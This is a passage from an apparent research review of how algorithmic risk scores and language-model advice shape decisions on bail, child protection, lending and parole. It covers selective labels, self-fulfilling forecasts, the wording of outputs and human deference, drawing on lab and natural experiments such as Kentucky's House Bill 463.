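The odds of an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high in the high-risk group, so the score does carry information about harm. But the county went too far in concluding that the tool picks out only abuse-related injuries. It relied on the odds ratio for cancer among all children, which could be due to chance. Among children who are not Black, that ratio was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injury. High scores in that group may partly reflect poor health or frequent contact with hospitals. The link between score and injury was also consistently weaker for Black children, so the same high score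 was weaker evidence of danger for them.

### A forecast has to name an action

Vaithianathan and colleagues report that 13% of children in investigated reports entered foster care within two years, compared with 5% of those whose reports the county screened out. Because screeners chose the more worrying reports to investigate, these figures don't show whether investigations cause or prevent removals. Finding out would require comparing what happens to similar children when their reports are investigated and when they are screened out.

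A forecast meant to guide a decision therefore has to specify which choice it assumes. In bail, p in the threshold formula has to be the risk if the judge releases the defendant, since a defendant in jail has little opportunity to miss court. The forecast should also specify the terms of release. If text-message reminders would lower a defendant's chance of missing court from 30% to 15%, the 30% figure is a poor argument for jail.

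Investigating the family with the highest risk also may not do the most good. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of harm whether or not the county investigates, because an investigator can't change the source of the danger. Another has a 20% chance without an investigation and 5% with one. If the county can investigate only one family and chooses by risk, it will pick the first, where the visit achieves nothing. The Allegheny score cannot show this difference because it is calculated on the assumption that the county investigates. Vaithianathan and colleagues recognised that if investigations prevent removals, a low removal rate among investigated families could be a sign of success. They treated a high rate as the sign of a good choice because they assumed that many removals were inevitable.

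### Outcomes that nobody sees

Developers see an outcome only for people who received a particular decision. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's data, but the judge sees 40 of them threatening witnesses in the courtroom. The judge detains those 40 and releases the other 60. Police later rearrest six of the 60, or 10%. If the judge had also released the 40, police would have rearrested 16 of them.

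A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for people with this record, but the risk for the whole group is 22%. If a court that releases defendants below a 20% risk now relies on the model, it will release all 100 and see more than twice as many rearrests as it expected. The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the error, because it too would have used only the released defendants.

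How bad this is depends on what the judge saw. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between useful facts that are missing from the data and "noise", such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner. If the judge had detained 40 of the 100 because it was late in the afternoon, the 60 released would have been a fair sample, and the model's estimate would have been about right for everyone.

In Allegheny County, the data for the tool's second version held 82,211 records, but the developers could train the model only on the 45,801 from investigated reports. The other 44% had no usable outcome, because nobody knows whether a judge would have removed those children if their reports had been investigated. Yet the tool is mainly used to score new reports before anyone has decided whether to investigate, including many of the sort that screeners used to drop. If screeners dropped those reports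 for good reasons that the data do not show, the scores for similar families are probably too high.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose two groups of parolees behave the same way, but a model wrongly gives one group a 20% chance of returning to prison and the other a 10% chance. Parole officers see the scores and watch the group with the higher score more closely.

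| | Scored 20% | Scored 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Parolees | 100 | 100 |
| Break a parole condition | 30 | 30 |
| Violations that officers discover | Two in three | One in three |
| Return to prison | 20 | 10 |

The forecasts now look perfectly calibrated to an evaluator who compares them with the records, and a new model trained on those records will learn the same false difference. To show that the difference is false, someone would have to hide the scores from the officers for a random part of each group and see whether it disappeared.

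Allegheny County blocks the most obvious version of this loop by never showing investigators the score, so it can't directly make them look harder. Training the model only on investigated reports also helps, because the families in the data don't differ in whether they were investigated. A slower loop is still possible because the model uses a family's history with the agency, including earlier unconfirmed allegations. A high score leads to an investigation, the investigation adds to the family's file, and the longer file can raise the score the next time someone reports the family.

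Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. If a court sends reminders to everyone with a 30% risk of missing a hearing and only 15% then miss it, the model will look badly wrong even though it was useful. An evaluator who didn't know about the reminders might recommend scrapping the model.

### Models that imitate the decision-maker

Some researchers forecast officials' decisions on purpose. In a 2018 study of New York bail cases, discussed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model to predict what released defendants would do and another to predict which defendants judges would release. They found that releasing people in the order suggested by the second model would have produced better results than the decisions of the judges it was trained on.

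A model trained to copy judges' decisions can make fewer mistakes than the judges. Suppose judges should release all of 100 similar defendants, but they detain 20 because they are tired or dislike someone's manner. A model trained on these cases learns that judges usually release such people, so it recommends release for all 100 and avoids the 20 mistakes.

Now suppose that judges share a false belief about another type of defendant and wrongly detain 80 out of 100. The model learns that judges usually detain such people and recommends detention for all of them, which raises the number of mistakes from 80 to 100. Imitation therefore corrects judges' errors about a type of defendant only when most of their decisions about that type are right.

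Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus proposed a similar use of imitation for parole, which they called "synthetic crowdsourcing". Their model learns how a parole board usually decides a given kind of case, so that the board can notice when a decision departs from its usual practice. This could help to find prisoners who have a strong complaint because a different panel would have released them.

"What judges usually do" is therefore a fair guide when judges mostly agree on the aim, their mistakes differ from case to case, and the data include most of what should matter. It is a poor guide when judges share a prejudice, when the law has changed since they decided, or when they had good reasons for the decisions that look like exceptions. In the first example, if the 20 detained defendants had threatened witnesses, the model would have removed 20 correct decisions.

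Judges' habits can also reflect factors that the law tells them to ignore. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) builds on an experiment in which 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal in a war-crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction. The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no statistically significant effect. A good model of these judges would forecast harsher treatment for unsympathetic defendants. That forecast would be useful to a defence lawyer, but a court that adopted it as advice would officially approve a factor that none of the judges had mentioned in their written reasons.

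### Asking a language model what would happen and what should

Developers choose which event a conventional risk tool predicts before anyone uses it. A language model will answer whatever question the user types, so changing one word, from "would a judge release him?" to "should a judge release him?", may turn a forecast into a recommendation.

Early research asked language models for a forecast or a recommendation, but not both. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues gave a model descriptions of one person at a time, changed details such as race or gender, and counted how often it said yes. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 invented scenarios, each with two people who had identical qualifications but differed in race and often in gender, class or age. They asked the models what was likely to happen to each person and, separately,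 what should happen.

The results for criminal sentencing were the clearest. The table shows how often each model gave both defendants the same outcome.

| Model | Asked what is likely | Asked to decide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |

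Claude Opus 4.6 predicted different sentences for the two defendants in 95% of the pairs, usually a lighter one for the white defendant. When asked what sentence it would impose, it chose the same one for both defendants in every pair. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer whether it was asked to predict a sentence or choose one, so a defence lawyer who asked it what sentence to expect might have received the sentence it would recommend as fair instead of a forecast.

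Bhargava and colleagues did not compare the predictions with real sentences, so neither pattern shows which model forecasts better. GPT-5.5's predictions may have been too optimistic about the courts. Claude Opus 4.6's may have been exaggerated, since a difference in average sentences does not mean that nearly every matched pair of defendants receives different sentences.

The hiring and rental scenarios are harder to interpret because the prompt for the "should" question told the models to choose one candidate. Given that instruction, all six models tended to favour the candidate listed first. When Bhargava and colleagues removed the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally in 94% of these scenarios, up from 22%.

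Small changes to the question mattered too. With a shorter version of the prompt, the rate at which GPT-OSS 120B treated people equally differed by 51 percentage points between the two questions. Removing the word "likely" from the forecasting question cut the gap to 6 points, although the question still began with "In the real world". Removing "should" from the other question changed little, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker. An official who types "what sentence does he get?" hasn't made clear which of the two questions they are asking.

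Even a clear request for a forecast does not guarantee a useful one. Posner and Saran first had GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, decide the war-crimes appeal, and its decisions followed precedent and were unaffected by sympathy. They then asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It predicted 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. In one of the versions where it predicted 18, or 72%, only about 40% of the real judges had upheld the conviction, and in another all of them had. On average, its predictions differed from the judges' results by 23 percentage points, compared with 21 for its own decisions. With only 31 judges spread over four versions, this difference means little, but the nearly constant prediction suggests that the model was relying on the general fact that appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

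No published study seems to have asked a language model both "would this be granted?" and "should it be?" about the same loan or bail applications. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to forecast whether and when a borrower would repay in full or the lender would charge off the loan, and the model did about as well as conventional machine learning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests in which a model had to approve or reject applications itself. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, had an approval rate 3.5 percentage points higher for applications in flawless English than for the same applications with errors, and its stated reasoning mentioned the language in only about 1% of cases.

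That second result shows why the missing comparison would be useful. If human loan officers also penalize applicants for bad English, a model that accurately predicted their decisions would have to do the same. A bank could not tell from the approvals and rejections alone whether its model was predicting the officers' prejudice or was itself prejudiced.

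## Laboratory experiments on wording and deference

After a county or bank decides what its model will predict, someone still has to choose the words that appear on the screen. Few offices change those words without also changing the model, but researchers can run experiments that keep the cases the same and change only what the screen shows.

### A flag or an instruction

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) report the experiment that comes closest to comparing forecasts with recommendations. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each person read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental-health emergency and chose between sending medical help and calling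 the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

The summaries described each man as Caucasian or African-American, and some mentioned that he was Muslim. The researchers assigned these details at random, so the same emergency appeared with men of different identities. One group of participants had no advice, and the other four saw output from a language model that was either even-handed or biased towards suggesting the police for African-American and Muslim men. To make the biased version, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on just 2,000 short example sentences.

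For each version of the model, one group read a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Another group saw the message "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence" on calls where the recommendation would have been police help, and no message where it would have been medical help.

The table shows how much the odds of calling the police rose when the output pointed that way.

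| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

A ratio of 1 means that the output made no difference. If a clinician has a 30% chance of calling the police when the model favours medical help, a ratio of 2.74 would raise that chance to 54%, and 1.57 would raise it to 40%.

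Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men, but both groups did when given biased recommendations. With those recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a Caucasian man, and 1.49 times as high for a man described as Muslim. Among non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. Clinical experience did not clearly reduce the effect of the biased recommendations. When the biased advice came as flags instead, Adam and colleagues found no significant difference by race or religion in either group.

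An effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be about the same size in both. For race among clinicians, the ratio was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags, but the confidence intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the difference. The ratio for how far clinicians followed the biased model fell from 2.82 to 0.87, and chance is very unlikely to explain that drop. The experiment is strong evidence that the format of the output changes deference, and weaker evidence that flags keep racial bias out of decisions.

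### Whether the flag carried the same information

A flag and a recommendation carry the same information if the flag appears on exactly the cases where the recommendation would have been to call the police, and the reader knows this. Participants could partly work out which action a flag implied, because their instructions linked calling the police to expected violence. Anyone who did so would have responded to both formats in the same way, and any additional effect of the recommendation would be deference to being told what to do.

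But a flag alone doesn't show how large the risk is. If a model flags 60% of the calls that turn violent and 20% of those that don't, a flag triples the odds of violence, raising a 10% risk to 25%. If the model instead flags half of the harmless calls, a flag raises a 10% risk only to about 12%. People who saw eight calls had little chance of working out which kind of model they had. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 experiment on how people update beliefs after AI advice, suggests that people may not treat qualitative advice from an opaque algorithm as evidence of a known strength. The recommendation "You should call for police help" also leaves out how strong the evidence is, but it implies that the evidence is strong enough to act on.

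The formats also differed when the model favoured medical help, because the recommendation groups read advice to send it and the flag groups saw no message. The ratios in the table compare calls where the model favoured the police with calls where it favoured medical help, so for the recommendation groups they combine the effects of both kinds of advice. Some of the gap between the formats may come from the missing message. A second message for the flag groups, such as "our model found no sign of violence", would have made the comparison fairer.

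The flag also did not give a numerical forecast. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* leaves it to future experiments to compare the wording "more likely" with an explicit recommendation and a calibrated probability, which is the comparison most needed for bail and lending.

The unbiased model also lost influence when a flag replaced the recommendation. Its ratio fell from 2.74 to 1.57 among clinicians and from 2.87 to 1.18 among non-experts. The non-experts largely ignored both models' flags, so the softer wording didn't help them tell a fair model from an unfair one. Clinicians seemed to tell them apart, since they followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model pointed to the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

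Whether reducing the advice's influence improves decisions depends on how good the advice is. "Unbiased" here means only that the model treated the groups alike. An agency with an accurate model and poorly informed staff could make worse decisions after switching to flags.

The summaries stated race and religion outright, which also limits the results. One said that a man had not been drinking because he was "a practicing Muslim". Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or an accent might have brought out prejudice that this wording did not. They also discarded 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, more than four times as many as they kept, but only 15 from clinicians, so the clinicians' results deserve more trust.

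### A forecast can change how people weigh risk

People may use a forecast as more than information even when it comes without advice. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) gave people a percentage risk and no suggested action. They recruited 2,140 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered government home-improvement loans, which are meant partly to help people on low incomes.

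A score can change people's estimates of risk, the threshold of risk at which they decide differently, or both, and their decisions alone don't show which. Green and Chen therefore had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the rest make decisions, with and without scores. Asking the decision-makers for estimates too would have made them all think harder about risk, including those who saw no score. Instead, each decision was matched to the average estimate that other people had made for the same case with the same information.

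| | Bail, no score | Bail, score shown | Loans, no score | Loans, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

Scores made the estimates more accurate in both settings. In the loan setting they also cut the average risk estimate by more than a third, yet refusals did not fall. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of being refused by someone who saw no score and an 18.8% chance of being refused by someone who did. Refusals dropped to 14.9% in a simulation where scores changed only the estimates, but came to 23.2% when the simulation also included the change in how people treated risk. Green and Chen conclude that greater aversion to risk cancelled the increase in loans that the better forecasts should have produced.

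In the bail setting, scores made people more sensitive to differences in risk. At an estimated risk of 30%, people who saw a score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain the defendant, and at 60% they were 8.7 points more likely to. In the simulation, this change in how people weighed risk lowered the overall detention rate by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

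The bail pattern is roughly what McLaughlin and Spiess would predict if people faced a penalty for contradicting low scores as well as high ones. The loan pattern doesn't fit that explanation, because even applicants with low estimated risks did worse when people saw scores. Participants also faced no penalty for disagreeing with a score. A shift in attention is a more plausible cause. A screen that displays the chance of default and nothing about the purpose of the loan may make default seem like the main question. People didn't seem to notice this shift, since those who had seen scores expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk.

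The loan result may simply reflect how participants were paid. Those who estimated risks could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, while those who made decisions earned a flat $3 and had less reason to study the score. If the decision-makers mostly ignored it, they would have kept believing that the average risk was about 38% and would have refused about the same share of applicants, as they did. Green and Chen call the other group's estimates a reasonable proxy for the decision-makers' beliefs, and they report that their data rule out some rival explanations, such as greater confidence. Asking the decision-makers afterward what risk they had in mind would have been a more direct test.

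The bail result may have a similar weakness. Without a score, people probably disagree more about each defendant. The group's average estimate is then a poorer guide to what any one person believed, so decisions will look less sensitive to risk than they were. The experiment is good evidence that better forecasts can fail to produce correspondingly better decisions, but weaker evidence about why.

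### How far advice moves people

Other laboratory studies asked people to predict reoffending instead of deciding what to do about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a 2019 study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This figure can understate deference because it includes cases where participants already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. If they had initially agreed with it on 80% of defendants, for example, they would have changed their predictions in about a third of the cases where they disagreed.

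In an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had lay people use pretrial risk scores. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw the scores predicted better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm. The scores reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, though their effects differed by race among high-risk defendants. In a pure prediction task like this, participants would on average have done better by copying the algorithm.

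Neither study shows how advice affects the choice to detain someone. Green and Chen describe two smaller experiments that measured decisions in simulated sentencing. Among 83 law students, a risk assessment led to a longer sentence for a high-risk defendant and a shorter one for a low-risk defendant. Among 340 judges, it made incarceration more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a better-off one. The judges' result suggests that a score does not make people uniformly harsher or more lenient. Because the researchers compared only decisions, the result does not show whether the judges changed their estimates of risk or gave risk more weight.

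### Professionals who resist advice and absorb its bias

Automation bias, or excessive deference to a model, would be a serious problem for laws that rely on human reviewers to catch the model's mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for this bias in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

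The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. These applicants added up as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received money on trust and chose how much to return. Models trained on the results predicted who would be a good hire or a good borrower. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

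About a third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told both of these groups which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither model closely. They chose an applicant with a much better overall grade only about 55% of the time, although copying the model would have earned most of them more. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The generic model, which strongly favoured men, still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair model showed no clear preference for either sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also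 made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

A weak influence on each decision can visibly affect a group because it always pushes in the same direction. If people choose at random between equally qualified men and women, they will pick about 500 men from 1,000 pairs. If a model that favors the man raises his chance of being chosen to 55%, that number rises to about 550, although someone watching a single decision would see little sign of the model's influence.

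This may be why the Commission's accounts of the experiment differ so much in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024), a summary on the Commission's website, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI system whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use advice from a model, rather than automation bias. But the same people can underuse good advice and still adopt some of a model's bias, so an applicant can lose a loan because of her gender even if the loan officer ignores the model most of the time.

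The warning about discrimination did not make people follow the generic model any less. Later interviews and group discussions with thirteen of the professionals suggest one reason, which is that they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model. Thirteen volunteers aren't representative of 1,411 people, but a reviewer who thinks a biased model reflects company policy has an obvious reason to follow it.

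Professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with either model as without one. Other experiments suggest that people follow advice selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock predictive-policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Such selectivity may protect people from some of a system's errors, but it also means a fair system will do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

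Selective following also makes agreement rates a poor measure of deference. An officer whose decisions match 75% of recommendations may have made all of those matching decisions without the system. Another whose decisions match 40% may have changed half of the matching decisions because of it. To tell these officers apart, researchers need to know what each would have decided without advice, either from a control group or from a first answer given before the advice appears.

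*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something the system did not flag. Softer wording on the crisis line's flags might reduce errors of commission, but it cannot help on calls where no flag appears.

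The review can't show how common automation bias is, because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. It also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on the subject. It is useful for identifying when people check a system's output less, which happens when checking is hard and their workload is heavy. A system's good record can reduce checking further. Experience may help, but experienced users also over-rely on systems.

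### Explanations and language models

Language models can attach fluent reasons to any output. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how such reasons affect people's reliance on a model's predictions. Its 320 online participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a set income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

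People followed the predictions significantly more often when a neutral explanation came with them, but their accuracy did not change measurably. Extremely persuasive explanations led to less reliance than neutral ones, although the researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness. People also took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

A later exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy stayed the same. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. When a model is right 70% of the time, the extra reliance on wrong predictions must be a little over twice the extra reliance on right ones to cancel the benefit. For example, following right predictions 3 percentage points more often adds 2.1 correct answers per 100 cases, and following wrong ones 7 points more often removes 2.1. Marusich and colleagues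 had too few participants to measure a gain or loss of a point or two, so a small net effect remains possible. They did find that people who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Participants in this task only had to predict, so the forecast was also the answer. A loan officer must also decide how much risk to accept, and a fluent explanation that covers only why an applicant may default might affect that decision too. The experiment did not test this, but that possibility is consistent with Romeo and Conti's review, which concludes that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Among the Dutch police officers, explanations made no difference to trust.

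Language models can also pass on prejudice through advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that biased recommendations altered the hiring decisions of 528 people in a résumé-screening experiment. Together with the crisis-line and Joint Research Centre experiments, this is fairly consistent evidence that people absorb some bias from the models advising them, at least when the output includes or clearly implies a recommendation.

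No published experiment seems to have given sitting judges a language model's advice on bail, parole or sentencing. Posner and Saran tested how GPT-4o decides a case in the judge's place, but not what a judge would do after reading its answer.

### When following the advice looks bad

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that going against a recommendation has a downside for the decision-maker, but following one can have a downside too. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The job paid $10, and the 30% of workers whom a human resources evaluator judged best would be offered the same job again for $20.

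Workers gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. One group knew that the evaluator would see only their final accuracy, while a second group knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

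The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. If the evaluator obeyed, it was a poor strategy for workers to avoid being seen following the AI. Almog also told some workers that the evaluator had been assured of their good record on the platform, but this did not remove the effect.

A second part of the experiment suggests that workers worried about seeming unsure of themselves. They could choose which of their qualities the employer's public feedback would emphasise, and the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also disclose their use of AI. The worry had some basis. When Almog later rehired workers to evaluate one another, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, even though only accuracy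 affected their pay.

This suggests that pressure in courts and agencies can push staff away from a recommendation as well as towards it. Reviewing every override gives staff a reason to comply, but checking for people who agree with the tool too often gives them a reason to disagree, perhaps in cases where the tool is right. Almog's workers were sorting images, so their mistakes could not harm a child or release a dangerous defendant. In bail decisions, fear of being blamed for a released defendant's crime may well outweigh any wish to seem independent, but this experiment can't show which is stronger.

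### From vignettes to casework

Random assignment allows Adam and colleagues to attribute the difference between their groups to what appeared on the screen, but a court can't infer from their result how large the difference would be among its own judges. In the war-crimes experiment that Posner and Saran built on, students who decided the same appeal as professional judges ignored the defendant's sympathetic portrayal, much as GPT-4o did. The portrayal did sway the judges, so testing only the students would have led to the wrong conclusion about judges.

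Green and Chen defend lay samples by arguing that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as everyone else, and that lay people in earlier experiments behaved much like real judges using risk scores. They also accept that their results do not show how experts make real decisions. Lay experiments are probably better suited to finding problems cheaply before an agency adopts a tool than to estimating how many more people the agency will detain.

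Laboratory cases are also simpler than real ones. Participants usually get a short list of relevant facts, whereas a judge may have police reports, victim statements and a defendant in the courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make this point about comparisons between human and machine predictions, but it applies equally to advice. A score might stand out more in a confusing file because it is the one clear number, or it might matter less because the judge has so much else to consider.

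Participants in the crisis-line and bail experiments could not be taken to court or criticized in the press for a mistake. The recommendation therefore had extra influence in the crisis-line study even though participants risked almost nothing by deviating from it. Real liability could increase that influence, especially where a record shows that an official ignored explicit advice and someone was hurt. It could also make officials check more carefully.

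Most participants also finished quickly, judging eight calls, 12 pairs of applicants or 30 defendants. The bail and loan tasks took about 19 minutes on average. The experiments therefore lacked the long queues and heavy workloads that Romeo and Conti associate with over-reliance. Marusich and colleagues also told people after every answer whether they had been right, while a parole board may wait years to find out and never learns whether it was right about the prisoners it kept inside.

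Repeated use could change how people read a flag. The phrase "flagged for risk of violence" was new to Adam's participants, who could treat it as one fact among several. If supervisors questioned every worker who didn't call the police after a flag, staff would soon learn to read it as an order.

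## What happened when scores or recommendations were added or withdrawn

Occasionally a new law or a computer fault changes what officials in courts and agencies see, and researchers can then compare real decisions made with and without the change. These natural experiments are hard to interpret because other things usually change at the same time.

### Kentucky adds advice to a forecast

Kentucky changed the advice that accompanied its risk scores, but little else. After an arrest, a pretrial officer employed by the courts phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could add whether the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest was low, moderate or high. The officer worked out the level from 12 yes-or-no questions. House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, kept the same questions and points but recommended release without money bail for all defendants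 at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

Albright sets out two theories of what such a recommendation does. If it only provides information, the judge's decisions should stay the same, because she already knew that the risk was low or moderate. If it reduces the blame she would face for a mistake, she should become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, because she can say that she followed the legislature's advice if one of them commits a crime. Her decisions about high-risk defendants should not change. McLaughlin and Spiess model an added penalty for going against advice rather than reduced blame for following it, but either would push the judge towards the recommended action.

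The recommendations were far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had released people without money bail in only 32% of cases. Legislators chose to recommend leniency for scores below 14 on the 24-point scale, but to keep the judges' existing rate they would have had to set the cutoff at 4.

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Among other changes, House Bill 463 directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which would have kept many mild cases from reaching bail judges. Albright left out the offences affected by that change so that a different mix of defendants would not be mistaken for a change in how judges decided.

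One of the two designs, difference-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group. After June 2011, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of roughly half. The paper's regression table, which covers 142,466 cases, gives a similar rise of 16 to 17 points. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges still went against the advice in more than half of the cases it covered.

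This design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Albright found no sign that they were diverging beforehand. But the state had revised its risk questions in March 2011, leaving less than three months of usable data from before the law, so a slow drift would have been hard to detect. The comparison would also mislead if judges had taken the lack of advice on high-risk defendants as a warning and treated them more harshly. That doesn't seem to have happened, since decisions about high-risk defendants were nearly identical before and after the law.

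The other design uses only defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points was a "moderate" risk and, after June 2011, came with a recommendation, while someone with 14 points was "high" risk and did not. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the boundary than just above it. Some of that gap comes from the label, and some arises because defendants just above the boundary more often had a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Of defendants with 14 points, 16% got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

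### Judges who had not been using the levels

The law required officers to mention the risk level in the phone call, which had previously been optional. If some judges began hearing the levels only in June 2011, they received a forecast and a recommendation at the same time, and part of the 6.2 points is due to the forecast.

To find out how many judges this affected, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the law recommended leniency on both sides.

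| Boundary | Does the advice differ across it after June 2011? | Gap in lenient bail before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | No | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Yes | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

If every judge who hears the levels responds to them in the same way, the gap of 7.9 points before the law implies that judges were using the levels in 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of cases. In the other 20%, the difference between "moderate" and "high" was new information. Even if the label caused the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points, its effect in the cases where judges used it was at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. New information in a fifth of cases therefore accounts for at most 1.6 points, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation. Dividing by the base of 16% gives Albright's main result, a rise of 30 to 40% among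 defendants near the boundary.

The lower figure depends heavily on the 80%, which is a rough estimate. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant, so judges may have used the levels in nearly every case, or in far fewer than 80%. If they used them in only half of cases, the label's effect could have been as large as 13 points. Half of that is 6.5, enough to explain the entire 6.2 without any effect from the recommendation.

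A simpler check avoids this problem by looking only at misdemeanours in which the defendant had no risk factors, about 7% of the cases. A judge would know within seconds that such a person was low risk, so being told the risk level should have made little difference. Judges had already been lenient in 66% of these cases, and after the law the share rose by about 15 percentage points. This is probably the study's best evidence that the recommendation had an effect separate from the forecast's.

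The table also shows that the forecast affected decisions even when the recommendation was the same. Judges were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to be lenient when they heard "low" than when they heard "moderate" about defendants whose scores were one point apart. This may have been rational, since the judges never heard the scores and the average low-risk defendant was safer than the average moderate-risk one. But a county that gives its judges only a label influences their decisions by choosing the cutoffs between labels.

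### Is blame the explanation?

Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected, and the results have other possible explanations. The recommendation came from a statute, so judges may have followed it because they thought elected legislators were entitled to set bail policy. In New York, where legislators also tried to reduce the use of bail, judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright treats this as a sign that judges use the law to deflect blame, but a judge who felt bound by the law might say the same. A recommendation from a software company wouldn't have a statute's authority, so it might have a smaller effect than Kentucky's.

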